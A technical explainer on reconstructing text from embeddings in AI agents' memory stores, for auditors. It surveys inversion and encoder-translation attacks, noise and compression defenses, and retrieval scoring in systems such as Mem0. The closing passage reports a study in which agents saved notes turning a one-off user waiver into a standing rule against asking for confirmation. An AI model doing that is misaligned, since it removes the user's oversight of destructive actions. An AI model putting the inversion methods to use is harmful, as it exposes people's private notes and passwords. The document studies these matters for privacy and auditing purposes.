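Here $E_V$ and $E_A$ are tables with one vector per row. The formula on the right is ordinary least squares, the calculation that fits a straight line to points on a graph. It takes a single step. The auditor then multiplies each remaining stored vector by $W$ and gives the result to her decoder.

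If the auditor's encoder places every text in the four-entry memory 60° further round than the operator's does, she can find $W$, a rotation by 60°, from two entries whose texts she knows. A and C are at 10° and 120° in the store, and her encoder places their texts at 70° and 180°. She applies $W$ to B's vector at 50°, gets 110°, and uses her decoder to generate a text for that position. Real encoders don't differ by an exact rotation, so the fit leaves some error, which more pairs of vectors reduce.

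Chen and colleagues trained their decoder on 150,000 English texts from the web and tested it on 200 others. They measured the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest series of words that the original and the recovered text share in the same order. With 1,000 pairs of texts and embeddings, the decoder scored between 38 and 46, depending on the encoder, and about 41 on two from OpenAI. Vec2text scored below 20 with the same pairs.

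A recovered text can score in the forties or higher and still lose the most important fact in the original. If entry A came back as "the user confirmed the May schedule", it would share "the user", "the" and "May" with the original, in that order. Those four words, out of eight in the original and six in the recovered text, give a ROUGE-L of 57, but the recovered text doesn't say that the user waived confirmation. Chen and colleagues also measured how well names, dates and other specific items survived. On ada-002, the F1 score was 53 for products and 34 for organizations but only 14 for dates.

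The claim that one leaked pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack is weaker still. With one pair, the attack scored about 10, while random vectors scored 7. Thirty pairs raised the score above 20. Much of the remaining error comes from the decoder, which scored only 54 even on embeddings from its own encoder, which need no conversion. A better decoder would probably improve the results considerably.

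An earlier method, from Huang, Tsai and colleagues' *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), also needs only pairs of texts and embeddings. It trains a substitute encoder to imitate the hidden one, then uses the substitute to train a decoder. According to Chen and colleagues, this took about 8,000 pairs. On one set of texts embedded with ada-002, Raelijohn and colleagues report that the method achieved a ROUGE-L of about 22, compared with 14 for GEIA.

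ALGEN needs texts paired with their leaked vectors, because the auditor computes $E_A$ by running her own encoder on those texts. Raelijohn and colleagues also list it as a method that needs only the vectors, which can't be right. If an operator deleted fifty notes from an agent's memory but their vectors are still in the index file, the auditor can use the surviving notes and their vectors as the pairs. With a thousand surviving notes, written by the same agent about the same work, she would have about as many pairs as Chen and colleagues used, and she wouldn't have to ask anyone for access to the agent's encoder.

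### Queries without training

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the auditor can query the encoder but has no pairs from the store. It argues that methods such as ZSinvert need too many queries, and that alignment methods such as ALGEN assume the auditor has texts from the same domain as the hidden ones.

Zero2Text combines the two approaches. A pretrained language model proposes candidate sentences, and the program embeds them with a local encoder that costs nothing to run. A matrix converts these vectors into estimates of what the operator's encoder would return, and the program ranks the candidates by how close their estimates are to the stored vector. Each answer from the operator's encoder provides another pair, which the program uses to recalculate the matrix before the next round.

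The calculation is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in the matrix. With local embeddings in the rows of $X$ and the encoder's answers in the rows of $Y$, it gives

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without that term, a handful of pairs would leave most of the matrix undetermined. With it, the program gets a usable, if crude, estimate from the start.

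Kim and colleagues call the method training-free. No neural network needs training, but the program does fit a new matrix as it runs. The pairs it collects become more useful as the candidates get closer to the hidden text, because the matrix only has to be accurate near that text.

An auditor who can query the encoder can do more than one who has only a fixed set of text-embedding pairs. She can create as many pairs as she can pay for, then use ALGEN or even train vec2text. She can also test new guesses at the text by embedding them, which someone with a thousand pairs and no access to the encoder can't do.

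### When nobody knows the encoder

An operator who cooperates can tell the auditor which encoder the store uses. Otherwise, the auditor can narrow the choice by checking the length of the vectors, though many encoders produce 768 numbers. Raelijohn and colleagues found that search results can narrow it further. They sent questions to a search system over documents they also had, ran the same questions through 13 open encoders, and ruled out every encoder that returned different documents. When the system returned three documents, each of 1,249 of the 7,433 questions they generated was enough on its own to identify the encoder, as was each of 11 strings of random letters. The method works only if the right encoder is among the candidates and the auditor has the documents, which she may not have for a private memory.

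*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) addresses the hardest case, in which an auditor has a set of vectors and knows only that they came from English text. She doesn't know the texts or which encoder produced the vectors, can't query that encoder, and has no texts paired with their vectors. The paper's program, vec2vec, learns to translate the vectors into those of an encoder she does have.

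Jha and colleagues argue that this is possible because encoders trained for the same purpose arrange meanings in the same way, even if their raw numbers have nothing in common. In either space, notes about invoices would cluster near notes about payments, and both clusters would be far from notes about holidays. With enough vectors, a program might match the two arrangements by their shapes alone, much as someone could match an unlabeled map of a coastline to a labeled one.

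The program has an input adapter for each encoder, which converts its vectors into a shared latent space, a common set of coordinates that belongs to neither encoder. A shared network processes them there, and an output adapter converts the result into the vectors of whichever encoder the auditor wants. If $F_1$ translates from the unknown encoder to the known one and $F_2$ translates back, one of the training goals is to make

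$$\left\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\right\|^2$$

as small as possible for every stored vector $x$, and likewise in the other direction. This is cycle consistency. A vector that goes out and back should arrive where it began, just as a sentence that someone translates into French and back should keep its meaning.

Cycle consistency alone can't find the right translation. If the true difference between two encoders were a rotation by 60°, a program that rotated everything by 200° and then back would also pass the test perfectly. It would also preserve the distances between the vectors, another training goal. So vec2vec also trains discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and adjusts the translation until they can't. A wrong rotation would put clusters where the known encoder has none, which a discriminator could detect. When Jha and colleagues removed any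 one of these three parts, the share of vectors whose translation landed closest to the right target fell from 91% to about zero.

They trained each translator on two sets of a million embeddings, made from different 64-token passages of the same Wikipedia-based collection. For each test vector, they checked whether its translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the 8,191 others in the batch. It was in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders, even for encoders with quite different designs. Results on tweets were similar for most pairs, but some pairs did far worse on medical records.

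An agent's memory may be too small for this method to work. The success rate was 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the encoders and 81% with 50,000. A company-wide store could have that many entries, but an assistant that has taken a few thousand notes for one person doesn't. The main experiments also drew both training sets from the same kind of text. For an auditor, one set would come from the agent's notes and the other from text she guessed might resemble them, so the two arrangements of vectors would match less well.

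A correct translation is still a vector, and what an auditor can learn from it depends on how she reads it. If she only wants to know an attribute of the entry, such as its topic, she can embed a list of labels with the known encoder and see which is closest to the translated vector. On tweets with 19 possible topics, the nearest label was correct for 24% to 38% of translated vectors. Embeddings from the known encoder itself did no better (24% to 34%), so most of the errors come from matching short labels to tweets. This test can only return labels on her list. For entry A, it might return "permissions" or "file management", but it would probably return the same label for a note that the user insists on confirmation.

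Jha and colleagues also tried to recover text by running ZSinvert on the translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the output revealed anything about the original email. With the best pair of encoders, 80% of the emails passed this test, but any information counted, however little. An email asking someone to approve an expense report came back as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement, and one that listed trades for a man called John came back with "future transactions" and "John G". An investigator could use this output to decide which vectors deserve more work, but it would be a poor basis for quoting an email.

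### Asking a language model about a vector

The methods described so far all try to reconstruct the original text. Ondov and colleagues instead trained a language model, ctELM, to answer requests about embeddings. A prompt can combine words with a vector. For example, it can ask for a plain-language summary of "the abstract", followed by the abstract's embedding. The approach builds on a model that Tennenholtz and colleagues made in 2024 for film reviews.

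Ondov and colleagues added an adapter to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion parameters. The adapter is a small two-layer network that converts an embedding into the kind of vector Llama uses internally for a token. They trained the adapter and adjusted Llama on about 190,000 abstracts of clinical trials, using five tasks. In three tasks, the model received one embedding and had to reproduce the abstract, write one of its sections or summarize it in plain language. In the other two, it received two embeddings and had to list five things the trials had in common or five differences between them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers for the summaries, similarities and differences from the original texts.

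Ondov and colleagues scored each output by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the correct answer. Their reconstructions of abstracts averaging 304 tokens scored 0.87. Vec2text, after further training on the same abstracts, scored 0.77, or 0.82 when given a separate embedding for each section. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because vec2text runs on a much smaller model. The score is also a weak measure of detail. The guess that gave Nabo Gass the wrong birthday and an invented town scored 0.99, though with a different encoder.

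Auditors would benefit mainly from being able to ask about several vectors together. If two deleted notes have nearly identical embeddings, a list of their differences might be more useful than two unreliable reconstructions. But Ondov and colleagues consider such models specific to the texts and tasks they were trained on, so someone would have to build a version for agents' notes, using the right encoder and a large collection of similar notes.

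In another experiment, Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of pairs of randomly chosen trials and had ctELM generate an abstract from each resulting vector. Two medically trained members of the team then tried to tell the generated abstracts from real ones. They mistook the generated abstract for the real one 44% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. Ondov and colleagues count this as a success, since they want the model to generate plausible new trials. But it also gives auditors a reason for caution, because it shows that ctELM can turn a vector that no text produced into a detailed, believable document, and an auditor couldn't tell from the wording that the trial never took place.

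## Can an auditor rely on recovered text?

Someone who steals a vector database can tolerate many errors. If she inverts ten thousand embeddings and a few hundred come back with a name next to a diagnosis, she can use those and ignore the rest. An auditor is responsible for every text she relies on. If she reports that a user waived confirmation when the note said that he insisted on it, her report does more harm than no report. She needs names, numbers and negations to be right, and she needs to know which recovered texts are wrong. DeChant's test for memories that people can't read directly is just as strict, since it requires information to be accurate and complete.

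A test by Morris and colleagues on clinical notes shows how much these standards differ. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized hospital records, in a version to which other researchers had added made-up names. Morris and colleagues kept only notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2text, their method of guessing a text and repeatedly correcting the guess, recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. That would be good enough for a thief who wants to know who was in the hospital, but about three-quarters of the notes an auditor read would contain at least one error.

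In one note, the recovered text changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson". It still described an infant on a breathing tube but garbled some nearby abbreviations. An investigator who searched the records for Arpson would find no one or the wrong person. General words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were recovered best in these notes and specific medical terms such as "posterior" and "hypoxic" worst, but an inquiry into a treatment error would probably depend on those medical terms.

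### Short instructions from three encoders

Many agents' notes are a single sentence. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested vec2text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, a little longer than entries A and B of the four-entry memory. They trained vec2text on web passages separately for each of three encoders: GTR-base, Mistral's mistral-embed and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Training took about 60 hours on five graphics cards for each of the two commercial encoders.

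The study used 800 texts of each of five types. The general instructions came from a public collection of user prompts, and a language model paraphrased each one to make the second type. The health-related instructions came from the same collection and were selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". The other two types were Wikipedia passages and short pieces of code. Vec2text corrected its guess at each text up to five times, keeping only one guess at a time. A recovered text counted as exact if it matched the original once whitespace was stripped and capitalization ignored.

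The table gives the percentage of exact matches, with BERTScore in brackets. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning on a scale up to 100. It uses a language model to match each token with its closest counterpart in the other text.

| Text type | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% (93.7) | 31.6% (96.2) | 47.4% (97.9) |
| General instructions | 11.1% (92.5) | 18.5% (93.7) | 24.5% (95.1) |
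| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% (91.1) | 12.6% (88.7) | 19.8% (91.5) |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% (87.4) | 9.9% (89.0) | 14.4% (90.7) |
| Short code | 6.0% (60.9) | 7.0% (47.1) | 9.8% (67.7) |

BERTScore is above 87 for all the prose, but a text can score well even if an important word is wrong, because all the other tokens still match. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment. Elaasar and Lopes caution that some of their printed examples fall outside the length range, so the examples illustrate the errors but don't show how common each one is. They didn't separately measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived.

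The paper acknowledges limits to its percentages. Vec2text was trained only once per encoder, and the paper reports no confidence intervals, so small differences in the table may be chance. It also includes no tests on shuffled or missing embeddings, which would have shown how much of the output the language model could produce without information from the embedding. This matters most for the health-related instructions, because many of them may open with a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model could guess. These texts are also prompts about health, not medical records. More corrections or a wider search might recover more text than the percentages show.

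Suppose an auditor has text-embedding-3-small vectors for 1,000 notes, and the notes are as easy to recover as the general instructions. Vec2text would return about 245 notes exactly and 755 with at least one difference. The margin of error for a sample of 800 is about three percentage points, so the number of exact recoveries could be from 215 to 275, even before allowing for differences between instructions and agents' notes. Some of the 755 would have harmless differences, such as "remote teams" for "a remote team". Others might have a wrong date or lack a "not", and the auditor couldn't tell from the wording.

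The odds are worse when a question depends on several notes. To find out what the user said about confirming deletions, the auditor needs both A and B. If she has a 24.5% chance of recovering each note exactly, and the two chances are independent, she recovers both about 6% of the time.

### Checking a recovered text against its vector

An auditor who can query the encoder doesn't have to take the output on trust. She can embed the recovered text and compare it with the stored vector, and a cosine similarity of 1 almost certainly means that she has the right text. In the example above, this check would let her pick out most of the 245 exact recoveries without seeing the originals. (It might reject a few that differ only in capitalization, which can change an embedding.)

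For the check to work, the auditor must use the same version of the encoder as the agent and prepare the text the same way. If the agent's program put the date in front of each note before embedding it, she must too. If the store compresses each number to one byte, as Turso's layout for agent memory does, she must compress her own embedding the same way before comparing the two.

A score just below 1 is much weaker evidence that the recovered text is exact. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the vec2text experiments. In the one on web passages of about 81 tokens, embedded with OpenAI's ada-002, the recovered texts had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but only 8.1% were exact. The embedding reflects the whole passage, so one wrong detail may barely change it. If changing "May" to "March" moved entry A's embedding by 2°, the similarity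 would be 0.9994, which rounds to 1.00.

Morris and colleagues found that texts with a high similarity rarely had a low BLEU score. BLEU, which they report on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. This is evidence that a high similarity usually goes with roughly the right wording, at least for vec2text. But a sentence that has lost its "not" can still share most of its short runs of words with the original.

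Other methods can get high similarities with the wrong words. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on embeddings with added random noise. With the GTE-base encoder, texts from ZSinvert had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, but a token F1 of only 12 out of 100. Texts from the paper's own method, which builds on vec2text, had a lower similarity, 0.86, but a token F1 of 63. An auditor who kept whichever text had the higher similarity would usually have discarded the better one. ZSinvert searches for wordings that raise the similarity, so a high similarity is weak evidence that it found the right words.

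The check would also fail if different texts had nearly equal embeddings. If the embeddings of "the user waived confirmation" and "the user demanded confirmation" differed by less than the store's rounding error, the auditor could not tell from the vectors which one the agent had saved. Earlier researchers showed that texts with no words in common can have similar embeddings. Morris and colleagues found no sign of this problem, but they acknowledge that vec2text may have learned not to produce such texts. In principle, someone who planted an entry in an agent's memory could word it so that its embedding was close to that of an innocent sentence. Vec2text might then return the innocent sentence with a high score.

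A near miss can still be useful if only one detail is in doubt. If the date is in doubt, the auditor can embed the sentence with each of the 366 possible days and check whether any brings the similarity to 1. For "Arpson", she could try every surname on the hospital's staff list. This works only if the rest of the sentence is right. Otherwise no candidate reaches 1, and she learns only that an error remains somewhere.

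If the text of some entries survives, the auditor can also measure how reliable the similarity scores are for this store. She would invert those entries' vectors as if the text were missing, then count how often a recovery with a similarity of, say, 0.99 or more has a wrong name or a missing negation. That error rate would apply to the agent's notes better than any figure from Wikipedia or hospital records.

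### Passwords and the length of the hidden text

Seputis and Langerak reproduced the main result with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, against 92% in the original paper. But they recovered only 4.8% of 32-token web passages from ada-002 embeddings, against 60.9% in the original. Morris and colleagues had trained a model especially for 32-token texts but hadn't released it, so Seputis and Langerak used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens.

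They conclude that vec2text is sensitive to the length of the hidden text and works best near the length it was trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their tests the 128-token model recovered Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, almost perfectly. One difference is that the questions were complete, while they had cut the web passages off at 32 tokens, often in mid-sentence. An auditor can't tell from an embedding how long the text was, so she might have to run several models on each vector and use the re-embedding check to choose among the results.

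Seputis and Langerak also tried vec2text on passwords leaked from the web host 000Webhost in 2015, using 1,000 at each of three difficulty levels. It recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings. Vec2text had not been trained specifically on passwords, so the ada-002 results are worrying for anyone whose agent has stored one.

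Even 4% is worthwhile for a thief, who can try each recovered password on the login page and lose nothing when it fails. An auditor is more likely to care about the account numbers, order numbers and file names in an agent's notes. As with passwords, one wrong character makes these useless, and the rest of the sentence gives little help in correcting it. The auditor would have to reject any that didn't score 1 on the re-embedding check.

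### Noise

An operator can make stolen vectors harder to invert by changing them slightly before storing them. Morris and colleagues tested the simplest version, which adds a random amount to each number in the embedding. The amounts follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the noise level is the curve's standard deviation. The table shows the effect on 32-token texts embedded with GTR-base. Search quality is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

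| Noise level | Search quality | BLEU of recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text says that BLEU drops by 10% and search still works at a noise level of 0.1, but the appendix shows that result at 0.001, and search has collapsed by 0.1. The main text's figure is presumably a mistake. According to the appendix, noise of 0.01 removes almost nine-tenths of the BLEU score and reduces search performance by only 2%.

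Noise also spoils the re-embedding check. In an embedding of 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 has a typical length of $0.01\times\sqrt{768}\approx 0.28$. If the original embedding had length 1, even the correct text would have a similarity of only about 0.96 to the stored vector. When the encoder adds fresh noise to every embedding it returns, the auditor's own embedding of the guess is noisy as well. If $z$ is the clean embedding of the hidden text, $f(\hat{x})$ the clean embedding of the guess, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ the two lots of noise, the difference between the two vectors is

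$$\bigl(z-f(\hat{x})\bigr)+(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)$$

Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap". The first part shrinks as the guess improves, but the second keeps a typical length of about 0.39, so vec2text ends up correcting the text to fit the noise. An auditor can remove $\epsilon_2$ by embedding her guess many times and averaging the results. She can't do the same for $\epsilon_1$, because the store holds only one noisy copy of the hidden text's embedding.

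An auditor can still choose between two specific texts if she knows that one of them is right. If their clean embeddings are a distance $\delta$ apart and the noise level is $\sigma$, the wrong text's embedding is closer to the stored vector with probability $\Phi(-\delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two embeddings of length 1 with a similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so with noise of 0.01 the risk of choosing wrongly is negligible. At a similarity of 0.999 it is about 1%, and at 0.9999 it is about 24%. So an auditor who already suspected what a note said could often confirm it, provided that one of her two versions was correct word for word. This is only a calculation, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

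They did test whether a program could remove enough of the noise to make inversion work again. Their method, DAEI, first trains a network to clean up noisy embeddings. Such training normally requires the clean embeddings as targets, but a statistical formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate can estimate the remaining error from the noisy ones alone if the noise level is known. DAEI then trains vec2text on the cleaned embeddings and cleans the embedding of every guess before comparing it with the target.

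With GTR-base and noise of 0.01, a vec2text model trained directly on noisy embeddings scored 19 BLEU, and DAEI scored 49. Without noise, vec2text scored 63. The corresponding scores with GTE-base were 12, 32 and 44. An operator who relies on this kind of noise to protect customers' notes has reason to worry.

An auditor gains less, because text recovered with a BLEU score of 49 can still contain wrong names, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many texts DAEI recovered exactly. On GTR-base, the first stage of cleaning raised the average similarity between the noisy and clean embeddings only from 0.918 to 0.932, so the auditor still has no vector that the correct text would match with a similarity of 1. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a network trained only to remove noise may pull embeddings toward the average of its training texts. If so, the unusual details of a note might be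 the first to disappear.

### Compression

Seputis and Langerak found that storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which many operators do to save space, also hinders inversion. Their main method scales each embedding so its largest number becomes 127, then rounds every number to the nearest integer. On five collections embedded with GTR-base, BLEU fell from 36–63 to 16–27, while search quality barely changed.

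That drop is puzzlingly large. If the largest number in an embedding is 0.2, the rounding changes each number by at most 0.0008, yet random changes of about 0.001 in the noise test reduced BLEU by only 10%. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on compression as a defense. Seputis and Langerak warn that an attacker who knew about the compression could train a model on compressed embeddings. At 8 bits each, 768 numbers still hold 6,144 bits, far more than the 476 or so needed to specify 32 tokens.

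Compression also causes an auditor fewer problems than noise does, because rounding the same embedding always gives the same result. If she recovers the right text and compresses its embedding in the same way, the result should still match the stored vector.

### Vectors that a model can use but an auditor can't read

The hardest case for an auditor would be a memory that the agent could still use but inversion could no longer recover. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) built something like this for prompts in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*. A small encoder on the user's device computes one vector for each token, averages the vectors in blocks of four and adds noise. A language model on the server, trained to work with these vectors, answers the user's question without receiving any of its words. A developer could save an agent's notes in the same form, although the system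 isn't a vector store and does no searching.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system answered 90% of the questions on a legal test correctly, and 59% and 70% on two medical tests. Yoon and colleagues then trained a GPT-2 model to recover the prompts. On one of the medical tests, it recovered 10% of the symptoms, 1% of the items in the medical history and almost none of the ages. It got the patient's sex right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. One prompt described a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis. The recovered version described a 28-year-old woman with asthma, repeated "asthma attack" dozens of times and ended with the correct question about the likely diagnosis. An auditor would at least see from the repetition that the recovery had failed.

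Larger blocks hide more but make the vectors less useful. On the legal test, going from blocks of 4 tokens to blocks of 16 reduced the ROUGE-L of the recovered prompts from 41 to 32 and the share of correct answers from 90% to 76%. (Many of the legal prompts share a long standard opening, which makes them look easier to recover than they are.)

A defense can also target the details that an auditor needs most. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a program that lets the owner of the data choose what to protect, such as names or diseases. SPARSE takes sentences that contain those words and makes copies without them. It trains a classifier to tell the embeddings of the two versions apart using as few of each embedding's numbers as possible. It then adds noise to the embeddings, most of it to those numbers.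 If this works as intended on an agent's notes, an auditor might recover the general subject of an entry, but not whom it was about.

These defenses work against an auditor who has only the vectors just as they do against a thief. If an operator protects the vectors and deletes the text, the auditor loses the chance to recover the agent's notes. To keep the notes open to inspection, the operator would have to save the text separately, perhaps encrypted with a key that the auditor can obtain. The auditor could then read the notes without inverting the vectors.

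## What does reading every entry leave unknown?

Suppose an auditor has none of the difficulties described so far. Every entry is in plain English, every vector comes from the text beside it, and she has read the whole memory. She knows everything that a search could return, but the language model receives only a few entries with any one request. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, separate the two with the formula

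$$m_t=\mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M},o_t)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole memory, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the part of the memory that goes into the prompt. The auditor has read $\mathcal{M}$. The agent's next action depends on $m_t$, and to work that out she needs to know what the Retrieve function does.

### How the program words the query

Rewording a query can change which entries the search returns. In the four-entry memory, the query "delete old files quickly" was at 25°, and with k = 1 the search returned A (the waived confirmation) but not B (the instruction to ask before deleting anything in the billing folder). If the user types "tidy up the billing folder" instead, and the encoder places this at 45°, B is 5° away and scores 0.996, while A is 35° away and scores 0.819. The search now returns B instead of A, even though the memory hasn't changed.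 With k = 2, it would also return D, about the folder's move in June, which scores 0.906, and the model still wouldn't receive the waiver.

The user may have had the same job in mind both times. If the old files are in the billing folder, the two requests differ only in which detail she mentioned.

The auditor also can't assume that the query is what the user typed, because the program may write its own. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues describe a program that does this in a simulated town called Smallville. When an inhabitant called John Lin sees his son Eddy taking a walk, the program fills in two templates, one asking about John's relationship with Eddy and one stating what Eddy is doing. It searches John's memory with each, and the language model condenses the results into a short summary. The summary goes into the prompt used to decide whether John reacts, in place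 of the entries themselves. So even when the search returns an entry, the summary may reword it and could leave out a qualification.

Mem0, the memory layer that extracts facts from conversations, also "cleans and enriches" the query before computing its embedding, according to Mem0's *Search Memory*. This may well improve the results. If the enriched version of "delete old files quickly" named the folder, its embedding would probably be closer to B. But the search would then depend on text that the user never wrote and the auditor may never have seen.

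The encoder matters as much as the query, since it determines all the angles. If a different encoder placed B at 35° and left everything else in place, B would rank above A on the original query, 0.985 to 0.966.

### Filters and keywords

The program rules out some entries before it compares any vectors. Mem0 requires every search to specify at least one user, agent, application or session, according to its developer reference, *Search Memories*. This stops one person's memories from appearing in another person's prompts, but it can also hide an entry that the agent needs. Suppose the user has a second agent that handles her invoices, and that agent saved B. If the office assistant's program searches only for entries with the assistant's own identifier, it won't find B, even if the query repeats B word for word.

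Developers can also filter by category or date and combine the conditions with AND, OR and NOT. An entry may have an expiration date, after which Mem0 leaves it out of search results unless the search is set to include expired entries. An auditor reading a printout of the whole memory could mistake an expired warning for a current one if they didn't check the date.

Mem0 then scores the remaining entries in three ways and combines the results into one number between 0 and 1. The first score is the similarity between the embeddings of the query and the entry. The second is BM25, a standard formula that scores an entry higher for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. The third is based on whether the query and the entry mention the same people, places or things. The reference doesn't give the formula for combining them. In another current system, OpenSearch's *Hybrid Search Agentic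 Memory API*, the developer sets the weights of the keyword and vector scores.

For the query "tidy up the billing folder", keyword matching would favor B and D, which both contain "billing folder". For "delete old files quickly", it would favor none of the four entries if the software matches only exact words. If the software treats "delete" and "deleting" as the same word, B's score would rise and might pass A's. So whether the agent receives the warning could depend on how the software handles word endings, which nobody could learn from reading B.

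### Recency and importance

Many programs also consider an entry's age or how much it seems to matter. Smallville's rule is the best-known example. *Generative Agents* gives the score of each memory as

$$\text{score}=\alpha_{1}\,\text{recency}+\alpha_{2}\,\text{importance}+\alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

with all three weights set to 1. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the query. Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of hours in the game since the program last retrieved the memory, so it falls by half in a little under six days. For importance, the language model rates each memory once, when the program saves it, on a scale from 1 (mundane, like brushing teeth) to 10 (poignant, like a breakup). Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out got an 8. Before adding the three numbers, the program rescales each of them so that the lowest memory gets 0 and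 the highest gets 1.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, although Mem0 doesn't list recency or importance among its scoring signals.

A simpler version is enough to reverse the result for the original query. Suppose a program adds 0.2 times recency to the cosine similarity, and that recency is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. With Smallville's rate of decay, this would mean that the program last retrieved A about 13 days ago and B about 21 hours ago. The scores are

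$$A: 0.966+0.2\times0.2=1.006,\qquad B: 0.906+0.2\times0.9=1.086$$

and B wins. Again, the text of the memory is the same as before.

Retrieving an entry restarts its clock, so earlier searches affect later ones. LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever*, a ready-made component for developers, works the same way, so frequently retrieved entries stay "fresh". An auditor could therefore change what the agent retrieves later. Suppose she uses the agent's own search to ask what the user has waived, and it returns A. A's recency goes back to 1 and its score on the original query rises to 1.166, which puts it ahead of B and removes the warning from the agent's next prompt. She can avoid this by searching a copy of the memory.

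Rescaling also makes an entry's score depend on unrelated entries. Suppose the program uses Smallville's rule and last retrieved A and B at the same time, more recently than C or D. Suppose also that the language model rated the importance of A at 7, B at 8, C at 3 and D at 2. A and B have equal recency, so their scores differ only in importance and relevance. After rescaling, A's importance is 0.83 and B's is 1. For relevance to "delete old files quickly", A has the highest similarity and gets 1, C has the lowest and gets 0, and B gets 0.94. Importance and relevance add up to 1.94 for B and 1.83 for A, so B ranks higher.

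Now the user deletes C, her note about short replies. D becomes the entry with the lowest similarity, and the same formula spreads the three remaining scores further apart. B's relevance drops to 0.77 and its total to 1.77, while A stays at 1.83. B now ranks below A, so the agent no longer retrieves B's warning about the billing folder. OpenSearch rescales its keyword and vector scores in the same way before averaging them, so similar reversals could happen there.

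An importance rating is a number that an auditor can look up if the store keeps it. But it records a language model's opinion when the entry was saved, on a scale that Park and colleagues designed for the emotional lives of simulated townspeople. A rule about a billing folder would probably score about as low as tidying a room, even if a lot of money depended on it.

### The cutoff and the second opinion

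After scoring, the program decides how many entries to use. By default, Mem0 returns up to ten and drops any whose semantic score is below 0.1. If the semantic score were the plain cosine similarity, C would score −0.087 and be dropped, even though there are only four entries. The agent would then write a long reply to a user who had asked for short ones. A developer can prevent this by setting the threshold to 0, but that would also let in irrelevant entries.

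Smallville's program includes as many of the top-ranked memories as fit into the model's context window, the maximum length of its prompt, rather than a fixed number k. How many fit depends on their length and on what else the prompt contains, so a long memory near the top can take the space of two short ones.

Some systems then use a reranker, a second model that rescores the results of the first search. Rerankers commonly process the query together with each entry instead of comparing two separately computed embeddings, so they can detect connections that the first search missed. A good one might move B above A, because a rule about asking first is relevant to a request to delete files, but only if the first search returned B. Mem0 recommends reranking when similarity alone misses nuance, but warns that it slows searches and can cost more.

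An auditor can't always tell from the manual whether the agent's program used a reranker. Mem0's developer reference lists reranking as off by default, while its search guide describes it as the default for anyone who has configured a reranker. The auditor needs the setting that the program used on the day in question.

She may also need the date and the software version. Mem0 accepts a reference date for questions about time, so a query containing "last month" could return different entries in June and in December. Mem0 also warns developers that a recent release changed the default settings and redesigned the search, adding the keyword and entity scores, so the same entries could give different results after the upgrade.

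Since the same release, Mem0 no longer updates old records when a new fact contradicts them. It only adds the new fact. For the user who switched from Python to Rust, the store would presumably contain both "prefers Python" and "switched to Rust", and the search would determine which one the agent uses. Luo and colleagues point out in their survey that outdated information can still closely match a query. An auditor who reads both entries will easily see which is newer, but the agent may receive only the older one.

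### Readable notes with unexpected effects

Even if the auditor knows that an entry was in the prompt, she may not be able to tell from its text what the agent will do with it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this with notes that agents wrote after harmless chores.

The researchers began with 20 routine jobs on a programmer's own computer, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The agent had a tool for saving notes. The first time it asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six variants of "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", with deletions as an example.

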